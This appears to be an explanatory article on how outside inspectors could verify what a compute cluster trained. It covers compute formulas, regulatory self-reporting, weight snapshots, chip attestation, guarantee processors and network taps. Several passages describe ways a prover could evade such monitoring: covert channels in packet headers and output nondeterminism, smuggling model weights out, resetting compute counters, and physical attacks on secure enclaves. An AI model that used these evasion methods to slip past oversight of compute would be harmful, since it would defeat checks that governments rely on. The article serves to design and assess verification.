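# Verifying what a compute cluster trained

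## What a count of training compute leaves out

Verification of AI training means checking, from outside, what a developer has trained on its computers. Researchers are studying it because governments may sign international agreements on AI, and each would need to know whether the others had kept to the agreed limits. Most proposals start from the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that advanced AI needs many specialized chips, which inspectors can find, count and restrict, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Proposed limits on training are therefore often limits on computation, or "compute". But an inspector who learns how much computation a group of chips performed still knows very little about what it was for.

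The literature borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that runs the chips and makes claims about what it ran. The verifier checks those claims without trusting the prover.

### What the number measures

A compute cluster is a group of specialized chips on a fast network that can work together on one job. Such a job is called a workload, and it might be training an AI model, answering a chatbot's users or simulating the climate. A modern AI model is a neural network. Training adjusts its weights (or parameters), which are the numbers that set how strongly one node of the network acts on the next.

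In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large and varied dataset, which for a language model consists of tokens (words and pieces of words). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, often with the optimizer's state (the running figures the training algorithm uses to work out its next step).

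The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). For each token, the model first computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. The estimate omits operations that grow with the length of text the model reads at once, but these are a small part of the total in large models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the estimate, with N as the number of active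 parameters, since some models use only part of their weights on each token.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens gets the same figure, because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens.

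These would be quite different models. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as optimal only for getting the lowest training error from a fixed training budget. The smaller model would be trained on 2,000. It would need a tenth of the compute per token it generated, and it would be far easier to run in secret. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters fits on a single H100, a common data-center chip. A government worried about copies of a model spreading would therefore want to know which of the two a cluster had trained.

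Neither count changes if the developer replaces the data with something dangerous. D measures only the quantity of text. If a tenth of the 1.4 trillion tokens were working attack code instead of encyclopedia articles, the run would still take 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The data can also differ in subtler ways. *Alignment Pretraining* studied how writing about AI in the training data affects whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Its models trained on 500 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP for each pre-training run, regardless of which writing about AI the data included.

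Total compute does not show whether the chips were training a model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers at about two FLOP per parameter per token, as it would for a paying customer, and then updates its weights at about six. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds the two together. Generating training data and testing a model are the same operation on the chips, because the model is producing text in both cases, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have to distinguish them by purpose. For the most capable class of models, developers should count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but need not count the compute used to test the model.

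### Who does the counting today

Current rules that refer to training compute rely on developers' own reports. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may choose any estimation method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgment, and it should document its assumptions. It can use the 6ND formula, or it can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model with only a billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours. At an assumed 50 percent of peak speed, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than was used to train Chinchilla.

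The Commission can go further by requesting information and evaluating models, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. But the developer supplies the initial compute figure. In the United States, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Federal rules are at an earlier stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills before Congress and reports that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

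### What a verifier may want to establish

A verifier could seek evidence for any of five claims. They run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

1. The cluster performed a certain amount of computation. The number of chips and their running time are enough for a rough figure.
2. The computation was training, or was not. Shavit points out that AI chips also do scientific work such as climate modeling, and knew of no straightforward way to tell from the chip which kind of job it is running.
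3. The run used the declared data and code. A ban on attack code in the training text depends on this, as does a cap on the share of training done by reinforcement learning.
4. The run produced these particular weights. Otherwise a developer could present a harmless run to the inspectors and deploy a model from a different one.
5. The cluster ran nothing else.

A developer can support the first four with records of what happened. The last is a claim that something did not happen, which the prover usually supports through compute accounting, by showing that its declared work used so much of the cluster's capacity that too little remained for a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such negative claims among those that a proposed security processor for AI chips could support.

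A 30 percent margin of error in a compute count is reasonable for deciding which developers a law covers, but it can be too large for verifying what a cluster trained, because it could hide the training of a second model. Thirty percent of Chinchilla's training compute is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is as much as the Commission estimates for training a model with 2.5 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens.

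*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organizes the verifier's task by the ways a prover could cheat. The prover first confidentially declares the large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The verifier must then establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Each of these two goals has two subgoals.

| Subgoal | What the verifier checks | What the prover might otherwise do |
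|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared training, inference or other work took place as declared | Declare a run that differs from the real one |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require | Declare forbidden work honestly and hope that nobody notices |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did no large-scale work that the prover left out | Run a secret job on a known cluster |
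| 2.B | No large clusters exist that the prover left out | Run a secret job on a hidden cluster |

Subgoal 1.A covers the data, code and weights of a declared run. Subgoal 1.B covers whether those data and weights are acceptable, which depends on the rule in question. Subgoal 2.B is largely a search for hardware, using evidence from chip sales and buildings, while the other three subgoals concern what known chips did.

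The division is useful because a regime is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal. A prover who wants to cheat will pick the route the verifier is least likely to catch, so excellent checks on declared runs achieve little if a secret job on the same cluster would go undetected. Baker and colleagues note that a prover could also combine a small secret job on a known cluster with a small hidden cluster, neither large enough to count as a violation by itself. They propose setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the threshold for the whole, for instance at half. They limit the framework to large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and it may not apply to anything smaller.

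### Fixing the record in advance

To test a declaration, the verifier needs a detailed record of the training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the run's settings (including the random seeds), the training data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints saved during the run. With the transcript and the code, someone could in principle repeat the run and get almost the same weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define the goal more exactly as a series of tests that a prover will pass with high probability if, and only if, it has truthfully reported the dataset that produced the model.

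The transcript contains nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret, and a dishonest developer could rewrite it after learning what the inspectors suspect. Cryptographic hashes make such rewriting detectable without requiring the developer to reveal its secrets at the outset. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash or reconstruct the file from its hash.

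A prover who gives the verifier the hash of a checkpoint on the day it saves that checkpoint has made a commitment. The verifier learns nothing about the weights. If it asks for the checkpoint a year later, in a secure facility, it can recompute the hash and see whether this is the same file. (Where an outsider could guess the contents, the prover mixes in a secret random number before hashing, so that nobody can confirm a guess.)

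Commitments also make spot checks possible. In a Merkle tree, the prover hashes each entry of a long record, then hashes the hashes together in pairs until only one remains. This final hash commits the prover to every entry, and the prover can later reveal any entry and prove that it belongs to the record without revealing the rest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to inference. The prover commits to the full trace of a computation, then reveals a few entries along randomly chosen paths through it. Producing a proof this way took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof.

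However, a commitment doesn't show that a transcript is true, because a prover can commit to an invented one as easily as to a real one. A verifier also needs evidence that ties the transcript to events on the chips, such as hashes of the chips' memory or of the cluster's network traffic, taken during the work.

### Two states that fear both cheating and theft

The difficulty of verification depends on who the prover is. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", one that will break a rule if it can still appear compliant. If the prover is a company, a government can demand its records and prosecute its managers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers the harder case of how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following an agreement between them.

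A state has more ways to cheat than a company. It can use the resources of its intelligence services to attack hardware, software and supply chains. It also has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and hardware security specialists generally regard such access as enough to defeat a chip's built-in protections. Shavit adds that a government could order several firms to each contribute a small share of their chips to one secret run, so that an audit of any single firm would find little.

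The prover also has reasons to fear inspection. The declarations in Baker and colleagues' framework include model weights, data and training code, which are what a rival would most like to steal. An inspector can count missiles without taking them, but one who copies the weights has the model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a general transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less secure. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover even that. In some agreements each state is both prover and verifier, so it has reason to want thorough inspections abroad and shallow ones at home, but whatever it agrees to will apply to both.

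The verifier could repeat every declared run in full, the brute-force answer that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud mention, but this would take as much compute as the original runs and require access to all the prover's secrets. If either state built a monitoring device, the other would suspect a hidden back door. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a device that monitors a data center's traffic. The prover must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the verifier must not be able to use the device to extract the prover's proprietary information. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

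The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether monitoring built into the chips could satisfy two rival states. Their opinions ranged from feasible in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to impossible.

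## Recording evidence of what the chips ran

A verifier can have the chips record their own work, but it then has to trust the company that designed the chips, the factory that made them and whoever holds their secret keys. Alternatively, it can use a separate device outside the chips to monitor the cables or the power supply. The verifier can build that device itself, but must then guard the building to make sure that nothing important bypasses the device.

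Rival states would find it hard to trust each other's chips. American companies design most leading AI chips, so if the United States were the prover, China would have to rely on evidence from American chips about American work. Baker and colleagues still see reasons to develop both kinds of evidence. Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while some outside devices could work with chips already in use that are too insecure to provide trustworthy evidence themselves.

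### Random snapshots of the weights

Shavit's 2023 design relies on how developers train large models. Such a model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards of millions or billions of numbers and put one shard on each chip. Every training step updates every shard, so each chip always holds an up-to-date fragment of the model, which the verifier can use to test the prover's account of the run.

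1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) interrupts the work and briefly freezes the chip.
2. The chip copies its shard to the prover's own long-term storage and computes a hash of it.
3. The firmware saves the hash in memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only when the server confirms receipt.
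4. Inspectors later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this at the data center, or the prover can send the chips to a neutral site.
5. For each hash, the prover must produce the matching shard and a training transcript that leads to it.

Snapshots have to happen at random times because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before one. But they can be rare. Shavit's examples assume an average of one per chip every ten days.

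The verifier can learn almost nothing from a shard alone, because it does not know the rest of the model or even how many other shards there are. But a false transcript is extremely unlikely to produce the right shard by chance. Even with every number rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million numbers has 2^1,000,000 possible values. Shavit thinks it plausible, but does not prove, that a prover could not deliberately construct a second, innocent-looking transcript that ends in the same shard.

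Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose the prover owns C chips, each capable of a FLOP per day, and the run takes H FLOP over T days. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is a share H/(aTC) of all the prover's chips. If each chip takes f snapshots per day on average, a chip in the run has at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−fT). To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must therefore check at least s chips in every period of T days:

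s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

For example, a prover with 100,000 H100 chips might secretly train a model the size of Chinchilla in 30 days. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the run would occupy about 222 chips. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it, inspectors would have to check about 1,090 chips a month, or 13,300 a year. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about half of the chips, Shavit's figure drops to about 60 chips a year. The calculation assumes that the run continues to at least twice the legal limit. Snapshots from before the run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, because the prover could still have stopped in time.

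Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

All of this works only if the chip refuses any firmware that the chipmaker has not signed, and the chipmaker signs only versions that take snapshots. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. A government could still press the chipmaker to include a back door that turns off the snapshots. The prover could also attack the chip physically, though Shavit notes that most such attacks cause damage that would be very hard to hide from an inspector.

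The firmware cannot reliably distinguish training from other work, so some chips would also have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover agreed to have monitored. Nobody has built the system, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this kind of proof as needing research and development.

### Chips that report their own software

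Many processors can already produce a simpler record called an attestation, a signed statement about the software that a trusted execution environment (TEE) loaded. A TEE is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Cloud companies sell TEEs to customers who want to process confidential data on someone else's computer.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a process that begins when the machine starts. Software loads in stages, and the chip adds a hash of each stage to a running record called the measurement. A verifier requesting a report sends a random number, which the chip must include in its answer so that the prover cannot replay an old report. The chip signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to a secret that the manufacturer fused into the silicon. The verifier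 checks the certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expected.

Some companies want to extend this to training. *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on credible records of how a model was trained. In EQTY's approach, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software that the machine loads first. A temporary key signs all the code and data that the machine loads afterwards. An auditor with the full logs could check that the signatures match.

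An attestation shows which program a machine loaded, but not what that program does. To find that out, the verifier has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the measured program. The measurement can also omit settings that change how the program behaves, a risk that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. A prover could use such a setting to break the rules while every hash still matched.

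The manufacturer's keys are a more basic problem for a treaty. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report about any software without owning the chip. The certificates trace back to a few companies, such as AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, all American. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers from one country.

TEEs are also vulnerable to physical attacks, because chipmakers designed them mainly to stop attacks by software. A state can attach a device to the connection between a processor and its memory to capture the data passing through. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state to extract keys this way. An attacker can also disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks the signature on its firmware, so that forged firmware passes. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its TEE was secure against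 sophisticated physical tampering.

Frontier training would require thousands of chips to extend the protection to one another. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA's version worked on only one server at a time, though NVIDIA had indicated that later chips would support larger groups. In June 2026, Gloria Z described support on AI chips as less mature than on ordinary processors. Researchers had shown promising verification methods with a small model inside a single processor but had not yet tested them on frontier models.

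Even a perfect attestation covers only the environment that issued it. The software that manages a server could start a second environment and run a different model in it without requesting an attestation report. Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second. If 1 percent of that capacity were used for secret work, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days. That amount of computation is the stricter limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

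### A separate processor to check the chip

Petrie and Aarne describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) as having two main parts. A small guarantee processor attached to the AI chip would monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and the chip from tampering. For verification, the enclosure only needs to show that someone has opened it. To enforce a promise about future use, it would also have to disable the chip permanently, for instance with a destructive voltage surge, because the prover could otherwise break the enclosure and openly break the promise.

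In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the guarantee processor sits on the path data takes in and out of the AI chip, which reduces the need to trust what happens inside the chip. The card that connects each chip to the cluster's network is a promising place for it, since other companies can make these cards and data centers can replace them. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random portion of the chip's calculations. It needs to send out only a signed certificate that the work met the rule.

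A cap on training compute shows why the processors would have to cooperate. A developer can spread one run over thousands of chips, each of which does only a small share, or pass the result of one run to the next. Petrie and Aarne propose that the count should travel with the data:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor starts a new counter at zero.
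2. The guarantee processor counts the FLOP that its own chip performs.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced that data.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds the entries that are new to it. Where it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher number.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The log that returns to A lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Even with a million contributing chips, a log would take only about 30 megabytes, while the chips routinely send each other gigabytes.

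A developer could still try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, removing it from the cluster and bringing it back as ordinary outside data. To guard against this, the guarantee processors would record a hash of any large amount of incoming data. Either an auditor would have to confirm where the data came from, or there would be a waiting period before the cluster could use it. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a wait of three months, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP through repeated restarts.

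With FlexHEG, both states would still have to trust a chip, though a much simpler one than an AI chip. The simpler chip's designers could publish its whole design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of chips chosen at random. Each device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer.

The parts of this system are at very different stages. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for its own FLOP, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults in programs, and they would be weak protection against a determined cheat. Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures power use. They estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build the hardware for a full system into all leading designs. Older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years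 from the day a manufacturer starts work. If integration were straightforward, new firmware or add-on parts could be ready in two to four years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate for counters built into the chip. Developing them would take 18 months to four years, and the chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty that had to take effect within a year or two could not rely on new chips.

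### Following one packet through a network tap

Network taps avoid most of this delay because they attach to cables. Cankaya and colleagues designed theirs for the links between a data center and the outside world. When a model in the data center writes part of an answer to a user, the words leave in a packet with a payload (the words and some formatting) and a header (delivery information such as addresses).

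The packet first reaches an active warden, a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. A sender can hide information in header values that it chooses freely. For example, opening each connection from either port 5000 or port 5001 sends one bit, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests per second. The warden replaces such values with random numbers. Neither side may choose these numbers alone, so each side's equipment commits to a number, then both reveal theirs, and the warden combines the two. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the gaps between them carry no message.

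Optical splitters let the prover and the verifier each check that the warden used the agreed numbers. A splitter is a piece of glass fiber that divides the light in a cable between two paths. One path carries the traffic onward, and the other gives an observer a copy.

A processor that the verifier trusts then computes a hash of the payload, usually together with the payloads of neighboring packets, and sends it to the verifier over a separate fiber. The processor could leak confidential text over this link, so another splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them. The prover also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, and the verifier's processor checks that this device has not changed the hashes. With these checks, the design does not need a processor that both sides trust.

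The prover keeps the text and a record of which answers each hash covers. If a hash covers 150 packets and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. The verifier may challenge that hash months later. The prover must then submit both requests and the parts of the answers that the hash covers to a secure site, where computers repeat the work and check that it gives the same hash. If the prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

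The number of packets per hash affects privacy. Language models choose from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if a hash covered just one token in a standard format, the verifier could hash every possible token and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together. Very large groups would make each challenge require a lot of computation, since the prover would have to repeat all the work in the group.

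The prover would have to store a lot of data. In one worst-case estimate, 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens per second, and each token is sent with about 200 bytes of formatting. A year's traffic would total 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Better formatting and compression could reduce the volume many times over.

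### What taps at the edge can miss

The most serious leak that Cankaya and colleagues found is in the model's answers. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results, so the secure site has to tolerate small differences, and a prover can hide information in them. They estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, that amounts to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would eliminate most of this leak.

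Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives a rough estimate of only 100 bits per second for a well-constrained link. No one has tested the estimate on real traffic, and Cankaya considers this the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough.

Taps at the edge also do not directly stop secret training. They make it hard to get the results out unnoticed, but the model could stay inside the building. To see the training itself, a verifier would need taps on the internal networks, where chips exchange intermediate results, load data from storage and save checkpoints to it. These networks carry far more traffic, and taps on the links between chips could record only random samples of it. The position of the taps also matters, because some of Google's clusters connect more than 9,000 chips in a single unit. A whole frontier training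 run could take place inside one unit without any traffic crossing a tap placed between units.

Cankaya estimates that equipment for the edge of a data center with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the cost of the site, even with 100 times the expected traffic. Internal taps would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the cost of the site. Copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, are harder to tap because splitters work only on light. Cankaya expects manufacturers to need at least a year of preparation before they could begin making taps for copper.

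No one has yet built the complete device that Cankaya and colleagues describe, but the technology has precedents. The German stock exchange, where some traders try to hide what they do, uses dozens of specialized devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Other researchers have built active wardens that handle 100 gigabits per second.

### The MIRI reference architecture

Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a complete system that includes the taps. Its main principle is to keep recording separate from judging. The taps only hash the data that passes, without identifying it as a chat, a file or a checkpoint, and nobody can reprogram them, which leaves very little to attack. All the complicated software runs at the secure site, on a small random sample of the records. The two sides can update that software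 and apply it to old records, so tests developed later could expose a prover who cheats today.

A tap's hashes do not show what kind of data they cover, so the prover can supply a manifest, a list of claims such as "these hashes are a file download". The manifest helps the verifier choose what to challenge, and the secure site checks whether it is true. A challenge can go wrong in three ways. If the prover cannot produce data that matches the hash, it has failed. If repeating the work gives a different result, either the prover lied or something broke, and the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate if their own computers at the site give different results from each other. The draft does not say what an investigation would involve, which is partly a political question.

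Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building AI chips or general processors that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build trusted electronics for inspections, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One reason is that an attacker can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. In the MIRI system, each side relies on its own processors and checks the other side's output. Both sides need to inspect only simple physical parts, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures.

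This moves much of the burden to physical security. Guards and sensors would have to ensure that no unmonitored cable or radio signal leaves the building for as long as the agreement lasts. It is also unclear how much of a data center's ordinary traffic the prover could explain by repeating the work, since much of that traffic comes from file transfers and maintenance rather than training or inference.

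### Proving that one record belongs to a set

If a tap hashed every packet separately in the worst case above, it would produce about 6.3 × 10^15 hashes a year, or 200 petabytes. With a Merkle tree, the verifier could store a single hash instead. Take four records, R1 to R4. The tap hashes each record to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes these in pairs:

- h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together.
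- h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together.
- The root is the hash of h12 and h34 together.

The verifier keeps only the root. If it later asks for the third record, the prover supplies R3, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes R3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the root, R3 was the third record in the original set. The prover cannot substitute a different record, because changing R3 would change h3 and therefore the root.

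Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A set of about a million records needs 20 hashes, and a full year of the packets above would need 53, which is less than two kilobytes. A tap would send a new root at short intervals so that the prover could not alter recent records. Cankaya suggests that taps could sign the roots so that the verifier would notice if the prover removed any hashes on the way to the verifier.

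A Merkle proof shows that a record is in the set, but not that the set is complete. If traffic bypassed the tap, its hash would never enter the tree.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it shows | What the verifier must trust | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Fragments of the models that chips held at random moments | The chipmaker's firmware and keys, backed by inspections | Design only | Short pauses in training, plus inspectors |
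| TEE attestation | Which software a protected environment loaded | The manufacturer's design, factory and keys | In commercial use, but unproven for frontier training | Built into some current chips, with some loss of speed |
| FlexHEG | Whether the work met a rule, such as a FLOP cap | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Early prototype; 2–4 years for add-ons if all goes well, 3.7–7.9 years for integrated hardware | Goal of 1–2 percent of data center cost, or 5 percent if regulation requires it |
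| Taps at the edge | Data entering and leaving the data center | Its own hash processor and the guards around the site | Design; most components are on sale | About 0.01 percent of data center cost for equipment |
| Taps inside | Samples of traffic between chips, and data going to and from storage | As for taps at the edge | Open technical questions; at least a year of preparation for copper | About 0.2–1.5 percent of data center cost |

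The cost figures for taps understate the price of a working system because they leave out guards and the secure site. Taps still look like the better starting point for two rival states that want an agreement soon, because taps do not depend on the other side's chipmakers. Attestation may be enough for a government overseeing domestic companies, since a company would find it harder than a state would to hide a major effort to break into its own chips.

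Baker and colleagues place such methods in a wider scheme of six layers, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts:

1. Security features built into AI chips.
2. Network taps outside the chips.
3. Analog sensors outside the chips, such as power meters.
4. Programs that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. The work of national intelligence agencies.

TEE attestation and Shavit's snapshots belong to the first layer because both rely on the chip to record its own activity. Cankaya and colleagues' taps belong to the second. Baker and colleagues put FlexHEG in the second layer too because its guarantee processor can intercept the data that chips exchange, although a manufacturer could also build the processor into the chip.

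Each layer, fully developed, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a failure in one does not ruin the whole system. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons. A single back door from the chipmaker could defeat both attestation and weight snapshots, but it would not affect a whistleblower. The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

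## Making a training run exactly repeatable

Hashes make a record hard to falsify, but they can also make an honest prover fail a check. If a verifier repeats part of a declared run and one weight differs in its last binary digit, the hashes will not match. This often happens with ordinary training code, because the same code, data and random seed can give different weights on two machines, and occasionally in two runs on the same machine. Engineers know several ways to remove this nondeterminism, but they have tested them more thoroughly on inference than on large training runs.

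### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighboring values are therefore 8 apart, and the computer has to round 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. As a result, the order of a sum can change the answer:

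- (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, because rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction.
- (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1, because the two large numbers cancel first.

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which every entry of the result is a long sum of products. To save time, a chip splits each sum into parts, computes them in parallel and then combines the partial sums. Several things determine the order of the additions.

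One obstacle to exact repetition is that different chips' circuits add numbers differently. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA's matrix circuits add by feeding them chosen numbers. With 16-bit inputs, the A100's generation of chips adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight. The H100's generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more binary digit during the addition. In another example, four products with a true sum of 0.002 gave 0.0020 on an A100 but 0 on an L40S, another NVIDIA chip.

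Software also affects whether a run can be repeated exactly. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and NVIDIA's library has many kernels for matrix multiplication. The one it uses depends on the library version, the number format and the shape of the matrices. That shape depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples the chip processes together. A chatbot's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the same server.

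These effects give the same result under the same conditions. Kernels that use atomic additions are unpredictable because parallel threads add their partial sums to one place in memory in whatever order they finish, and that order varies from run to run.

When training runs on many chips, each chip works out from its own share of the data how the weights should change, and the chips then add their results together in an operation called an all-reduce. The communication software can pass partial sums around a ring or combine them in a tree, and this choice also changes the order of addition.

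The differences also build up during training. Once two machines have slightly different weights, they calculate slightly different updates at the next step and add new rounding errors. If each step enlarged an existing difference by just 0.1 percent, 10,000 steps would multiply it by about 22,000. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compared training runs on three types of NVIDIA chip, using the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types moved further apart as training went on. The final models could be about equally accurate and still make very different predictions.

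### How a tolerance helps a cheat

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to accept small differences, but the tolerance would have to be at least as wide as the differences between honest runs, and a prover could hide deviations within it.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured how much a prover could hide behind the differences between chips when a verifier repeats an A100's work on an H100. Misreporting the method used to compress the model's weights changed the output by 21 to 27 times the ordinary difference between the two chips, so a verifier would notice. Misreporting the batch size changed it by only 1.03 to 1.08 times that difference, so a prover could add undeclared items to a batch and blame the mismatch on the hardware. The leak through a model's answers, described earlier, relies on the same excuse.

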